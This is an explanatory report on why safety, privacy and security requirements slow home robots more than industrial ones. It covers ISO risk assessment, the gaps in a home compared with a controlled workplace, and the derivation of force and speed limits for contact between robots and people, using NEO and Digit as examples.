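# Why safety, privacy and security requirements slow home robots more than industrial ones, and how those requirements could mature

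## Home robots, factory robots and how their safety is judged

A home robot does useful work in a private home. The familiar ones clean floors. Since late 2025, a few companies have also begun taking orders for humanoids, robots with a head, arms and legs, intended for laundry, dishes and tidying. Engineers developed their methods for showing that a robot will not hurt anyone around factory and warehouse equipment, and those methods only partly apply in a home.

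In a warehouse, a humanoid robot about 1.7 metres tall and weighing 30 kilograms moves boxes from a rack to a conveyor inside a fenced area. Opening the gate stops it, and everyone on the shift is an adult who knows what the fence is for. In a kitchen, the same robot bends to load a dishwasher while a toddler holds on to the lower rack. Its arm makes much the same movement in both places, but an engineer who had judged the warehouse job safe would still have to start nearly from scratch in the kitchen, because the first judgement rested largely on the fence, the gate and the adults.

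The height and weight are those of NEO, a humanoid that the robotics company 1X sells for homes. 1X is also targeting industry. In December 2025, it announced that between 2026 and 2030 it would make up to 10,000 humanoids available to companies owned by EQT, a private equity firm (1X, 2025). Rocking Robots, a trade news site, lists warehousing, logistics and manufacturing among the intended uses. The agreement is a framework rather than an order, as an EQT partner explained in Axios' *Private equity giant EQT discusses its humanoid robot rollout* (2025). The plan also has robots working alongside staff, so warehouses may stop fencing robots off from people too.

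### Sorting robots by where they work

The December 2025 draft of the next edition of the International Organization for Standardization's robotics vocabulary (ISO, 2025) defines a robot as a programmed mechanism with a degree of autonomy that travels, handles things or positions them. It then classifies robots by intended use. An industrial robot is a reprogrammable arm, fixed in place or mounted on a mobile base, that does automation work in an industrial environment. A service robot performs useful tasks for people or equipment, in personal or professional use. Under this scheme, our humanoid changes from an industrial robot to a service robot when somebody takes it home, even if the robot itself is unchanged.

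The most important distinction for safety is whether the public can get near the robot. ISO 10218-2, revised in February 2025 (ISO, 2025), sets safety requirements for industrial robots as installed at a site. It does not apply to household use, consumer products or service robots that the public can reach. It also excludes the mobility hazards of arms mounted on mobile platforms, so a walking robot seems to fall partly outside it even in a warehouse. Here, an industrial robot therefore means one in a workplace that the public cannot freely enter, and a home robot means a service robot in a private dwelling. Mobile home robots with arms are the hard case because their joints can trap a person, a hazard that a disc-shaped vacuum cleaner does not have.

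A general-purpose robot is meant to do many tasks on request. Industrial arms are also "multipurpose", in ISO's word, but a technician programs each job, and someone can assess it before it runs. A general-purpose robot in a kitchen takes a spoken request, and nobody reviews the particular movement before the arm makes it.

Few such machines are on offer for homes in late 2026. NEO was still "upcoming" on 3 November, with first deliveries promised by the end of the year (Koetsier, 2026, *Your Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub*). The New York startup Tuesday Labs is taking refundable deposits on Voxel, a two-legged robot due in 2028 or later (*Media Monitor*, 2026). Tesla has delayed customer deliveries of its Optimus humanoid to late 2027 (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*).

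### Hazard, severity and likelihood

ISO 12100 sets out the general method for judging the safety of any machine. The 2010 edition is still the published one. In the October 2025 draft of its successor, ISO (2025) defines harm as physical injury or damage to health, a hazard as a potential source of harm, and risk as the combination of the harm's probability and severity. A third draft went to ballot in July 2026, and the text in Certifico's *ISO/DIS 12100.3* (2026) keeps these definitions word for word.

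Severity runs from slight injury through serious injury to death, and the designer has to consider the worst harm that can realistically occur even when it is improbable. Probability has parts of its own:

- how often, and for how long, people are exposed to the hazard
- how likely the event is that sets the harm off
- how well the people exposed could avoid or limit the harm

ISO gives no single formula for combining these. For many machines the data allow only a qualitative estimate, and the draft recommends working on reducing risk before trying to get precise numbers.

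When a motor bends a humanoid robot's arm, the gap between the forearm and upper arm closes, crushing any hand caught in it. This hazard is the same in a warehouse and a kitchen, but the risk differs. In the warehouse, the people who come within reach are mostly technicians, who do so rarely and for a few minutes, and who know to keep their fingers clear. In the kitchen, the robot may work for hours within reach of a child who does not know that its elbows are dangerous, may put a hand in because the arm is moving, and cannot free herself quickly.

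The designer also cannot dismiss the toddler as someone misusing the product, because risk assessment has to cover reasonably foreseeable misuse. ISO defines this as use the designer did not intend but which "can result from readily predictable human behaviour", and the draft lists children's behaviour as an example. Under the draft, a short or empty accident record does not justify presuming that the risk is low. Home humanoids have almost no record of any kind, so their makers cannot cite a lack of injuries as evidence of low risk.

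### The elbow in three steps

When the risk is too high, the designer reduces it in three steps, in a fixed order. The designer first changes the machine itself to remove or reduce the hazard, which ISO calls inherently safe design, then puts guards or protective devices between people and any remaining hazard, and finally warns people about whatever risk is left. Design changes come first because only they can remove a hazard altogether, and they tend to remain effective. Guards come next because they can break or a user in a hurry can bypass them, and warnings come last because people may not follow instructions.

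For the elbow, the design step is mostly geometry. The designer can make the gap wide enough that a hand fits safely even when the arm is fully bent, or narrow enough that no part of the body gets in. Both are harder in a home, because the body part at risk may be a toddler's finger, which can fit into a slot too narrow for an adult's hand. The designer can also limit the motor's force, so that the joint stalls before it injures a hand, or limit the forearm's mass and speed. Kinetic energy rises in proportion to mass but with the square of speed, so halving the speed reduces the energy more than halving the mass does. All of these measures involve trade-offs. For example, an elbow too weak to hurt a finger may also be too weak to lift a full laundry basket.

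1X's *NEO*, the robot's order page, gives an example of the design step. It describes low-energy tendon drives (motors that pull on cords, which keeps the moving parts light), a soft polymer body and joints that are "pinch proof" because a covering closes them off. These are the company's own descriptions, not test results. The covering arguably belongs to the guarding step, because ISO defines a guard as a physical barrier designed as part of the machine to provide protection. It also protects an otherwise dangerous joint only while the fabric stays intact. A forearm shaped so that no gap ever opened would belong to the design step.

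Guarding is much easier in a warehouse than in a kitchen. Warehouses usually leave the robot's elbow as it is and keep people away from the whole robot with a fence and an interlocked gate, or with a light curtain, a row of beams that stops the machine when a body interrupts them. Under the rules for such sensors, the machine must not restart just because the person has stepped back out of the beams. Somebody has to restart it deliberately, from a place where they can see that the area is empty. A kitchen is never reliably empty, and the robot is there to work among people. Whatever detects a child's hand has to travel with the robot and see into the crook of its arm while that arm is full of plates. An emergency stop also counts as a measure at this stage, but a toddler with trapped fingers will not press it, and a joint that only freezes will leave the hand trapped.

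The remaining safety measure is warnings. Warehouses use signs, training and supervised procedures, which an employer can enforce, while a home robot's owner gets only a manual and a page of frequently asked questions. TechRadar's *You can pre-order this charming Neo Home Robot today* quotes 1X's advice that users "should remain attentive during operation", especially near children, vulnerable people or pets, but notes that the launch video shows owners going out while the robot cleans. Makers of simpler machines also rely on warnings. Vorwerk's *What happens if my child or pet sits on the robot vacuum* says that children and pets should not sit on it. That may be adequate for a low, slow disc, but not for a robot's elbow, because ISO does not let a maker substitute warnings for design or guarding that could have been done, and because the person most at risk cannot read.

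After each step, the designer estimates the risk again and checks whether the measure has created a new hazard, such as a loose sleeve over the joint that could catch a finger. The process ends when the risk is tolerable, which ISO defines as the level "accepted in a given context based on the current values of society". Tolerability therefore depends on the setting. In a kitchen, parents may well refuse an injury rate that a warehouse and its insurers would accept. ISO 12100 deals with injury to people, so a cat's tail caught in the elbow or a pan dropped on the floor does not count as harm, although ISO notes that the same method would work for them.

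The three steps also apply in a home, but there the robot has no fence around it and warnings do little, so safety depends almost entirely on the machine's design and its onboard sensors. These measures are the slowest to engineer, and they reduce the robot's strength and speed the most.

### What a standard is, and how a law leans on it

A standard is a technical document that a committee of experts drafts and national standards bodies vote on. Following one is voluntary, so a company can sell a machine that meets no ISO standard as long as it obeys the law.

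Machinery safety standards fall into three types. Type-A standards, such as ISO 12100, set out principles for all machines. Type-B standards each cover one aspect of safety, such as safe distances, or one safeguard, such as interlocks, across many kinds of machine. Type-C standards give detailed requirements for a particular kind of machine, and they take precedence where they differ from the general ones. ISO 10218 is the type-C standard for industrial robots, and ISO 13482 is the nearest counterpart for robots that serve people in daily life. A detailed standard that fits the robot can save its maker time, because it already contains much of the hazard analysis and the measures for dealing with each hazard. Without one, the maker has to reason from general principles and then persuade others that the reasoning is sound.

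Legislators rely on standards because they do not want to write detailed technical rules themselves. European Union law states essential requirements in broad terms, and the European Commission asks the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for standards that fill in the detail. Once the Commission has formally listed a standard, a machine built to it is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. Following the standard is voluntary, but it is the easiest way to comply, because a maker who takes another route has to show by other means that the machine meets the requirements.

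The arrangement works only if the standard is ready in time. The EU's new Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, according to the testing company Intertek (2025). The Commission had asked for the supporting standards by 20 January 2026, according to the compliance firm IBF Solutions. Voting on the third draft of ISO 12100 did not close until September 2026, and Certifico, an Italian technical publisher, warns that the regulation may start to apply without a type-A standard to support it, since the 2010 edition does not cover all of the new requirements. The delay affects factory machines as well as home robots.

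### Safety, security and privacy

Safety concerns harm by accident, as when a robot's elbow closes on a child because the control software misjudged where she was. Security concerns harm by an intruder, who could cause the same injury by breaking into the robot over the internet and moving its arm. Privacy concerns the misuse of what the robot sees and hears, which can happen without an accident or a break-in, since an employee with authorized access can do it. 1X's NEO has two cameras and four microphones, and 1X offers an "Expert Mode" in which a staff member remotely supervises the robot through tasks it has not learned.

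ISO 12100 covers security only where a breach could lead to injury. The October 2025 draft normally excludes illegal misuse from risk assessment but makes an exception for cyber threats that could affect safety. It treats a security breach as a new way to trigger existing hazards, not as a hazard in itself. This fits the elbow example, since the gap and the motor are the same whoever gives the commands. The theft of a recording of a family at breakfast causes no injury in ISO's sense, so it falls outside the standard.

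Researchers tend to study safety, privacy and security separately. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies published between 2021 and 2025 and found that most dealt with physical safety, with fewer on cybersecurity, standards or social and ethical questions. Yet these aims can conflict within a single feature. NEO's owners can have people blurred in the video that a remote operator sees, according to the news aggregator Particle News. This protects privacy, but if the operator is moving the robot's arm at the dishwasher with a toddler beside it, enough blurring to hide who she is may also hide that her hand is in the crook of the robot's elbow. Software on the robot could use the unblurred video to stop the arm while the operator sees only the blurred version. The child's safety would then depend on that software, and someone would have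 to show how often it fails.

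## What a controlled workplace supplies that a home lacks

In a warehouse, part of somebody's job is to show how often a safety system fails. ISO's standards for industrial robots assume there is such a person, and much else about what ISO calls an industrial environment. In the part of ISO 10218 on installed robots, ISO (2025) defines this as a workplace where the public is not allowed, or where they can't reasonably be expected to be while the robot is operating. Factories, laboratories and warehouses qualify, and the people inside are "working adults". *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots*, an ISO working draft for robots that travel along the ground, has a similar definition and excludes household robots.

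The definition covers only who may enter, but a workplace that meets it usually has other things a home does not.

### Who does each job in a home

An industrial robot normally comes through an integrator, a firm that installs the robot and assesses the risks at the site. Under ISO's standard, the integrator's work includes dealing with lighting and power at the site, testing the safeguards, and providing a handbook on maintenance and emergencies. In a home, the owner unpacks the robot. An app may guide the setup and the robot may map the rooms, but neither is likely to detect that an open dishwasher door blocks a child's only way out from behind the robot.

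The next party is the employer, which in the United States must keep workplaces free from recognized hazards under the General Duty Clause of the workplace safety act. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) enforces the act, and its robotics manual guides officers inspecting sites with robots, according to NIOSH, the government's workplace safety research institute. But OSHA's *Policy as to domestic household employment activities in private residences* exempts people who privately hire help with cleaning, cooking or childcare in their own homes, and in a letter OSHA (2001) took the same view of care for the elderly. A nanny working beside a humanoid robot in a family's kitchen therefore lacks the protection that the act would give a warehouse worker beside the same machine.

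Employers are also responsible for training workers. Parents can teach an older child to keep away from a moving arm, but not a baby, a dog or every guest. In a workplace, opening an interlocked gate in the fence around a robot stops the robot. The nearest equivalents in a home are stair gates and doors, which don't stop the robot when someone opens them.

Industrial robots tend to repeat the same few tasks, so the integrator knows what the gripper will hold and where the arm will go. A home robot's tasks depend on what people ask for that day. A factory also has technicians who maintain the robots on a schedule, while a home depends on the maker's remote diagnostics and on the owner noticing damage, such as torn fabric over an elbow joint.

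Finally, somebody investigates accidents at work, and others can learn from the findings. OSHA's *Robotics* page still refers readers to a 1984 NIOSH publication about a worker who entered a robot's working range to do maintenance and was pinned against a steel safety pole. If a home robot injures a child, the parents may tell only a doctor, and no investigator comes to examine the scene. The maker may have the robot's logs, but it also has a commercial interest in what they show.

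OSHA's guidance divides responsibility for robot safety among the manufacturer, the integrator and the employer, as the law firm Orr & Reno's *OSHA Updates the Safety Guidance for Industrial Robots* explains. In a home, only the manufacturer remains, and the owner takes on parts of the other two roles, usually without the training for them and perhaps without realizing it.

### Must the maker design for every home?

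These gaps suggest an argument about what a home robot's maker has to do:

1. Industrial methods show that a robot is safe in a particular application, at a particular site.
2. The maker of a home robot sells one model into thousands of homes that it never sees.
3. Nobody else assesses those homes.
4. The maker therefore has to make the design safe for every home it can foresee.

The first premise is close to ISO's own position. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), the part of ISO 10218 that covers the robot by itself, treats it as "partly completed machinery". The completed machine is the application, which includes the gripper, the objects the robot handles, its program and the equipment around it. ISO avoids the term "collaborative robot" because only an application can be validated as collaborative. In the 1984 case, the hazard came from the robot and the pole together, so examining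 the robot alone would have missed it.

Still, some evidence applies wherever the robot is installed. Manufacturers of industrial robots must meet their own requirements before any integrator is involved, and a laboratory can certify a whole product line. The more protection is built into the machine, the more of the evidence applies across sites.

The first premise creates a further difficulty for a general-purpose robot. ISO notes that similar applications can carry different risks, and contrasts a small hot metal bolt with a large box of paper tissues. A home robot might carry towels and, five minutes later, a pan of hot oil. By ISO's definition, carrying the oil is arguably a new application, which nobody has assessed.

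The second premise is true of how companies sell appliances, but a robot maker could learn more about a home than a fridge maker can, by asking for a video of the rooms or using the robot's own map. Either would take away some of the household's privacy. The third premise is the weakest because it describes a business model, not homes. Qualified fitters often install gas boilers, and a robot maker could send an installer too, but the installer would see the home on only one day and could not supervise it afterwards.

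The conclusion is too strong, because the maker only has to reduce risk to a tolerable level and can limit what the robot is for. But the maker can't simply exclude difficult homes in the manual, because it must also allow for foreseeable misuse. In industry, the manufacturer and the integrator share this work, and ISO holds each to the misuse that a party in its role could reasonably foresee. The integrator has been on the site and may notice, for example, that the workers' shortest route to the canteen runs through the robot's cell.

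A home robot's maker has to do all of this from a distance. "Not for homes with children" is a weak limit because the maker can foresee that grandchildren will visit. The maker also can't assume that nobody will ask the robot to help a frail parent out of the bath. A limit is much stronger when it is built into the robot, for instance so that it won't lift a person or work on stairs. The maker can therefore design for the variety of homes, build in limits that don't depend on the owner's cooperation, or make the robot so weak and light that the variety hardly matters.

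Robot vacuums took that last route. Nobody inspects a living room before one starts work there, largely because it has so little energy. A typical vacuum weighs 4 kilograms and moves at 0.3 metres per second, which gives it a kinetic energy of about 0.2 joules. A 30-kilogram humanoid like NEO has 15 joules at a slow walk of 1 metre per second. If it topples and its centre of mass drops 0.8 metres, the fall releases about 235 joules, more than a thousand times the vacuum's energy. The vacuum's other hazards, such as a battery that could catch fire or a brush that could catch hair, are nearly the same in every home, so a laboratory can test for them once. That is why makers could get robot vacuums accepted as ordinary appliances. This route is little help to a robot that has to lift a laundry basket, because the mass, height and strength that make it useful also make it dangerous.

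### Digit, with and without its barriers

Agility Robotics makes Digit, a humanoid robot that moves plastic bins and similar loads. It weighs about 160 pounds (73 kilograms), according to the company's chief executive, Peggy Johnson, in McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker*. Agility's *Beyond the Hype* reports that Digit passed a field inspection at an online retailer's fulfilment site by a Nationally Recognized Testing Laboratory, a private laboratory that OSHA recognizes. Such inspections check for mechanical, electric-shock and interaction hazards. On that basis, Agility describes Digit as "regulatory-approved".

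That overstates what happened. SGS (2025), which runs both a recognized laboratory and a field evaluation service, explains that a field evaluation is a one-time assessment of a single piece of equipment after it is installed at its final location. Product certification instead requires standardized laboratory tests and regular audits of later units. OSHA's recognition of a laboratory covers product testing and certification but not field evaluations, for which the laboratory needs separate accreditation. Agility acknowledges that the evaluation is site-specific but argues that passing shows it has a repeatable process. That is plausible, though one site is weak evidence for it.

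The site also supplied the barriers. Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World*, which predates the launch of the company's newest model, reports that every humanoid Agility had deployed worked behind physical barriers. Agility had by then added an onboard safety computer and a pendant that lets the customer's staff intervene, but judged that these were not enough to guarantee the safety of people nearby. Johnson describes the enclosures as about waist high. The inspection is therefore evidence about Digit inside a cell among trained adults, and provides very little evidence about Digit in a room with other people.

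Agility unveiled Digit 5, a model for that second situation, in September 2026. According to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026), the robot uses new sensors and AI to recognize when people are near, and can stop or sit down to avoid a collision. It also signals with lights and sounds before it moves. Shipping should start in 2027. Agility has a commercial reason to build such a robot. Its chief business officer, Daniel Diez, points out that a warehouse cannot put plexiglass walls around each of 150 robots.

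Digit 5 moves protection from the site into the robot, which a home robot needs, but this only partly solves the problem for homes. Agility calls the new ability "cooperative safety" and defines it as working in the same space as people "at a safe distance". Aisles can provide that distance, but in a small kitchen a robot that stopped whenever someone came within two metres would rarely finish its work. A robot that helped a person directly would have to touch them, which raises the separate question of how much force is acceptable. The site also still provides some of the protection. *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* (Koetsier, 2026) describes a partnership with FORT Robotics that gives a human manager a pendant for stopping a robot at once, and adds systems that extend the robot's awareness beyond its own sensors. A home could have a pendant too, but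 it has no one whose job is to supervise the robot.

Diez says that "the path to getting to the home is through industry". The argument is that controlled sites let a company collect evidence where mistakes do less harm. Agility says it began in industry because it could predict who and what its robots would meet there, and check those predictions. It has logged more than 65,000 hours of operation at customers' sites. But its robots worked behind barriers, so those hours are mainly evidence about reliability, such as how often a robot falls or drops a bin, and include no encounters with toddlers. Hours from Digit 5 among warehouse staff will be more relevant, though still only for adults who know what the robot is. In *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder* (Koetsier, 2026), Erikk Cass of iMerit, a company that supplies data for training AI, makes a similar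 point, listing children, pets, clutter, changing light and half-hidden objects among the difficulties in homes. iMerit would gain from more data collection, but the list is hard to dispute.

Repeating Digit's inspection in each home would take a manageable amount of labour. If an inspector managed two homes a day for 220 days a year, 10,000 homes would take about 23 inspectors one year. But the results would go out of date. Intertek, another testing company, lists relocated equipment among the common reasons for a new evaluation, so moving house might require a second visit. A baby learning to crawl would change the risk more than moving house would, and a new dog might too. The inspector would also have to evaluate tasks that nobody had yet asked the robot to do. Inspections might be worthwhile for catching bad stairs or a cramped kitchen, but they could not do for a home robot what they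 did for Digit without something like Digit's cell to keep conditions constant.

### Places that are only partly controlled

A care home is both a home and a workplace. It has most of the organization of an industrial site, including an employer, trained staff, maintenance contracts and usually a procedure for reporting injuries. A manager can decide that a robot may carry linen only while a member of staff is in the corridor. But the residents are at least as vulnerable as the people in a family kitchen, and some may have dementia and walk up to the robot or take hold of it. ISO 10218 excludes both healthcare and places open to non-working adults, such as the residents.

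Suppose a professional furniture maker puts a robot arm in a garage attached to a house, fences off the arm and locks the door. The garage is a workplace that the public cannot enter, so it arguably meets ISO's definition. There may be no integrator unless the owner hires one, and the lock only works if the owner uses it consistently. Even so, the methods in ISO 10218 would fit this garage better than they would fit the care home.

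Whether a shop is a controlled workplace can depend on the time of day. During opening hours, customers of all ages walk the aisles, and ISO's industrial standards do not apply. Johnson notes that stores often receive stock and fill the shelves at night. With the doors locked and only employees inside, nobody would reasonably expect to find the public there, and the shop becomes something close to a warehouse. Agility likewise plans to expand into the back rooms of hospitals and shops, where trained employees work, before service counters, grocery stores and homes.

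How far industrial methods carry over thus depends mostly on who controls the site, and whether the site is a home is only a rough guide to that. A household could borrow the shop's solution and let the robot work while everyone is out, provided that a check more reliable than the owner's memory confirms that the house is empty. Or it could confine the robot to a laundry room with an interlocked door that stops the arm when anyone opens it. The laundry room would then be more like Digit's cell than like the kitchen, but the robot could not do kitchen work such as washing dishes.

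## How hard a robot may touch a person

A robot that washes dishes while a family uses the kitchen will eventually bump into someone. Factories have two main ways of letting robots work near people without a fence, and the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2 has a clause on each. Under speed and separation monitoring, sensors track how close people are, and the robot slows down and stops before it can reach them. Under power and force limiting, the robot may touch people, but the designer limits how hard.

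A robot needs a lot of room to avoid touching people by keeping its distance. Suppose a person walks at 1.6 metres per second towards a robot that is moving at 1 metre per second and needs half a second to detect them and stop. The person covers 0.8 metres in that time and the robot up to 0.5, so the robot has to start reacting when they are 1.3 metres apart, or farther if its sensors are imprecise. The gap between facing kitchen worktops is often no wider than that, so a home robot also needs a limit on how much force it can apply when it touches someone.

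### Pinned or pushed

How hard a robot may touch a person depends on whether the person can move away. In clamping, which ISO calls quasi-static contact, the robot pins part of the body against something. In a brief blow, or transient contact, the body can recoil. *Test Robot Arm for Collision with a Movable Object*, a test protocol from the European robot safety project COVR, gives the example of a worker who reaches into the robot's workspace to straighten a part that has slipped. The robot hits the worker's outstretched arm, which swings away, and the contact ends within half a second. The industrial limits for such short contacts are at least twice the limits for clamping because tissue tolerates short loads better (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026, *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*).

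A brief blow mostly uses up the energy the arm already has, but in a clamp the motor can keep pushing, so slowing the robot down is not enough without a cap on the motor's force. DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), guidance from Germany's statutory accident insurers, calls for a way for a trapped person to get free, such as a switch that releases the robot's brakes. If the designer cannot rule out clamping, only hands and arms should be at risk. A factory designer can achieve this by moving posts and tables away from the robot, but a kitchen is full of worktops, door frames and appliances. A push that would be brief in the middle of the room becomes a clamp when a child has her back against the fridge.

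Both kinds of contact have a force limit and a pressure limit. IBF Solutions explains that pressure usually matters for sharp-edged objects and force for broad contact, such as with a padded arm. The permitted force rises in proportion to the contact area until it reaches the force limit. Spreading the contact further does not raise it, because a wide, soft push can still overload deeper tissue or knock a person over.

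### Pain thresholds of healthy adults

The limits come from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 ISO technical specification for robots that share a workspace with people. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2 adopted these limits unchanged, according to Zanella and colleagues, but in an annex that ISO labels "informative", which makes them guidance.

Most of the limits are based on pain. Researchers at the University of Mainz measured when pressure starts to hurt at 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults. Behrens and Pliske (2019), whose team in Magdeburg used the same device, describe the procedure in *Human-Robot Collaboration*. An operator turns a hand crank that pushes a rod against the volunteer's body. As soon as the pressure becomes slightly painful, the volunteer moves a handheld switch and the rod springs back.

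The Magdeburg team also measured brief blows, which the Mainz study had not covered. They swung a weighted pendulum at each volunteer, a little faster each time, until the volunteer said "stop". Sleep masks and headphones playing nature sounds kept the volunteers from tensing their muscles before the blow. The team did not test the neck muscle, because pressure on the nerves near it could make someone faint. They estimated its limit from the jaw muscle instead.

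ISO/TS 15066 sets each limit at the third quartile of the measured pain thresholds, so a contact exactly at the limit would hurt about three-quarters of the people tested. In the Magdeburg tests, a blunt blow to the breastbone began to hurt at anywhere from 15 to 240 newtons, depending on the person (a newton is roughly the weight of a 100-gram apple). The limits still leave a margin for healthy adults, because the forces that hurt were well below those that cause severe injury.

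Some people would say that pain is too strict a standard, since family members bump into each other all the time. DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements* gives this view some support. It allows the criterion to be either the start of pain or the start of injury, meaning swelling or a small bruise, depending on the collision risk. To use the injury criterion at home, a maker would need to know how hard a contact must be to injure the people who live there.

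The existing numbers are also disputed. For a brief blow to the chest, ISO/TS 15066 allows 280 newtons, twice its clamping limit of 140. Behrens and Pliske propose 110 newtons for the breastbone and 120 for the chest muscle. They also found pressure thresholds lower than the Mainz values at most places on the body, and cite a 2019 South Korean study whose results match theirs. They do not believe the Mainz values are people's real pain thresholds. DGUV says the newer results have gone to the standards committees for the next revision.

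### From a force to a speed

A robot cannot easily limit the force of a collision once it has begun, because the impact may be nearly over before the motors respond. The designer can limit the robot's speed in advance, so the standard method converts a permitted force into a permitted speed.

Zanella and colleagues set out the derivation. It treats the collision as two masses with a spring between them. One mass is the part of the robot that effectively takes part in the blow, the other is the part of the person that does, and the spring is the person's soft tissue, with stiffness k. As the robot presses in, it slows down and the person speeds up until both move at the same speed. At that moment the tissue is at its most compressed. Some of the robot's energy is still in the motion of the two bodies, and the rest is in the spring:

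E = ½μv², where 1/μ = 1/m(person) + 1/m(robot)

Here v is the speed at which the two approach each other, and μ is called the reduced mass. It is always less than the smaller of the two masses. A spring compressed until it pushes back with force F holds this much energy:

E = F²/2k

Setting the two equal gives the highest speed that keeps the force within the limit:

v = F/√(μk)

For a blow to an adult's chest, the force limit is 280 newtons, the chest stiffness is 25 newtons per millimetre and the effective body mass is 40 kilograms. The chest can absorb 280² ÷ (2 × 25,000), or about 1.6 joules, before the force reaches the limit. If the robot's arm has an effective mass of 4 kilograms, the reduced mass of the arm and body is 3.6 kilograms and the highest permitted speed is 0.93 metres per second, roughly a slow walking pace.

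A heavier robot has to move more slowly, and so does one built to the lower limit that Behrens and Pliske propose for the breastbone:

| What hits the chest | Effective mass | Top speed at 280 N | Top speed at 110 N |
|---|---|---|---|
| The arm alone | 4 kg | 0.93 m/s | 0.36 m/s |
| The arm holding a 6 kg laundry basket | 10 kg | 0.63 m/s | 0.25 m/s |
| A whole 30 kg robot, walking | 30 kg | 0.43 m/s | 0.17 m/s |

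The last row is a worst case because it treats a humanoid as one rigid block, whereas its joints would give in a real collision. Even so, the choice between the two studies matters more here than whether the hand is empty or carrying a full laundry basket. At 0.36 metres per second, an arm takes almost three seconds to travel a metre, which would make unloading a dishwasher very slow.

The calculation also assumes that the tissue behaves like an ideal spring and that no energy is lost, for example to friction. The speed v is how fast the person and the robot approach each other, so the person's own movement counts. If a child runs into a motionless arm at 2 metres per second, the collision is well over the chest limit for an adult. Zanella and colleagues use the similar case of a person running into a stationary robot to ask what a robot could do to remain "safe" at all.

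### Heads, knives and hot pans

ISO/TS 15066 gives no permitted force for a brief blow to the skull, forehead or face, partly because the skull is so stiff. DGUV's test method uses a stiffness of 150 newtons per millimetre for the skull, six times its figure for the chest. By the same formula, if the 4-kilogram arm from the example hit a 4.4-kilogram head at 0.93 metres per second, the force would reach about 520 newtons. Behrens and Pliske, who tested gentle blows to the forehead, propose a limit of 130 newtons. Force is also a poor measure of injury risk, because a poke from a fingertip that would barely be felt on the chest can injure an eye.

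DGUV therefore wants the layout of the workplace to rule out contact with the head, even when people misuse the robot in foreseeable ways. Where that is impossible, the designer has to make such contact as rare as possible and measure it, and the eyes and larynx must never be a point of contact. One recommended measure is to shift the robot's large movements away from the head, for instance downwards at a table. This works for standing adults, but a kitchen worktop is about 90 centimetres high, roughly the height of many two-year-olds, so lowering the arm would bring it closer to a toddler's face. Adults' heads are also lower when they sit on the floor, lie on sofas or bend over dishwashers.

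Pressure limits are not a useful guide to when a blade cuts. Suppose a robot holds a knife, and a stretch of the edge 1 centimetre long and 0.1 millimetres wide touches someone's chest. The contact area is 0.01 square centimetres. The clamping pressure limit for the breastbone is 120 newtons per square centimetre, so the knife may press with only 1.2 newtons, less than a hundredth of the force limit for a clamped chest. But a sharp knife has a much thinner edge than this, and the pressure limits come from tests with a metal rod whose edges were rounded to a radius of 2 millimetres, so they are limits for pain from dull objects. The sensible rule for knives is to avoid contact altogether, by pointing the blade away from people, sheathing it, or refusing to carry it when anyone is near.

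How badly a hot pan burns someone depends mainly on its temperature and how long it touches the skin, so ISO refers designers to a separate standard on hot surfaces. Hot oil can burn someone the robot never touches if the arm stops abruptly and the oil spills. ISO 10218-2 does not cover the hazards of handling dangerous loads, such as molten metal and acids. Boiling oil is arguably such a load, but people will want home robots to cook.

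### People the measurements left out

The Magdeburg team excluded people above working age and anyone whose health might put them at risk or distort the results. That made sense for limits meant to protect workers. The Mainz volunteers were also healthy adults, so neither study can show how hard a robot may touch a baby, a child or a frail 85-year-old.

Scaling the adult numbers down by body weight would not solve this. If a 30-kilogram robot walks into a 12-kilogram toddler at 1 metre per second, and both are again treated as single masses, the reduced mass is half that in the earlier adult example, so half as much energy goes into squeezing the chest. But at the moment of greatest compression the child is moving backwards at 0.71 metres per second, against 0.43 for the adult, and is much more likely to fall and hit her head on the floor or the corner of a cupboard. A limit for toddlers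 would have to cover being knocked over as well as the force on the chest, and neither can simply be taken from the adult tables.

Pain thresholds protect workers because healthy people start to hurt well before they are injured. That gap may be small or absent in the older people whom care robots are supposed to help. A blow that would only hurt a younger person may fracture a brittle bone or seriously bruise someone on blood thinners. People with nerve damage may feel less pain and also have more fragile skin.

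The missing data is hard to collect because a toddler cannot consent to a pendulum test or reliably say when it starts to hurt, and an ethics committee would be right to refuse such a test. Researchers could test frail adults who consent, at very low forces. For children, they would probably have to combine injury records, computer models of the body and dummies like those used in car crash tests, although crash-test dummies are designed for far more violent impacts. The results would fit well in ISO 13482, the standard for service robots. Until then, a careful manufacturer would have to set limits much lower than the adult ones and justify the margin by reasoning instead of data. There is even less data on pets, and an accidental kick from a robot's foot could badly hurt a cat.

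### Light, soft bodies

One response is to build the robot so that even a bad collision exerts little force. In the formula, lowering the effective mass or the stiffness lowers the force. Tendon drives like NEO's keep the arm light. Lower gear ratios also reduce the effective mass, because a motor's rotor adds to it in proportion to the square of the gear ratio. A soft covering acts as a second spring in series with the person's tissue. If the covering is as soft as the chest, the combined stiffness halves and the permitted speed rises by about 40%, from 0.93 to 1.3 metres per second for the 4-kilogram arm.

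NEO's soft body helps, but the formula implies that a 30-kilogram robot walking slowly, at 1 metre per second, would need a covering that compresses by about 5 centimetres on impact to keep the force within 280 newtons. This again treats the robot as rigid, and a thinner covering could be enough if the joints also give way. No plausible padding would make it safe for the robot to fall on someone.

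Padding also gives little protection against clamping. It spreads the pressure, but a strong motor can keep squeezing through it. Padding doesn't cover whatever the robot is holding either, so a robot with a padded forearm can still hit somebody with a cast-iron pan.

*Home robots can already walk* (Vargas, 2026) reports that NEO's hands also have touch sensors and force control, which could make ordinary contact gentler. Under DGUV's rules, however, testers may count a limit on force or speed only if it is a designated safety function, which has to meet demanding reliability requirements. Otherwise, they have to switch the limit off or assume the worst case. If 1X's force control is ordinary software, a tester following those rules could count NEO's padding but not its force control.

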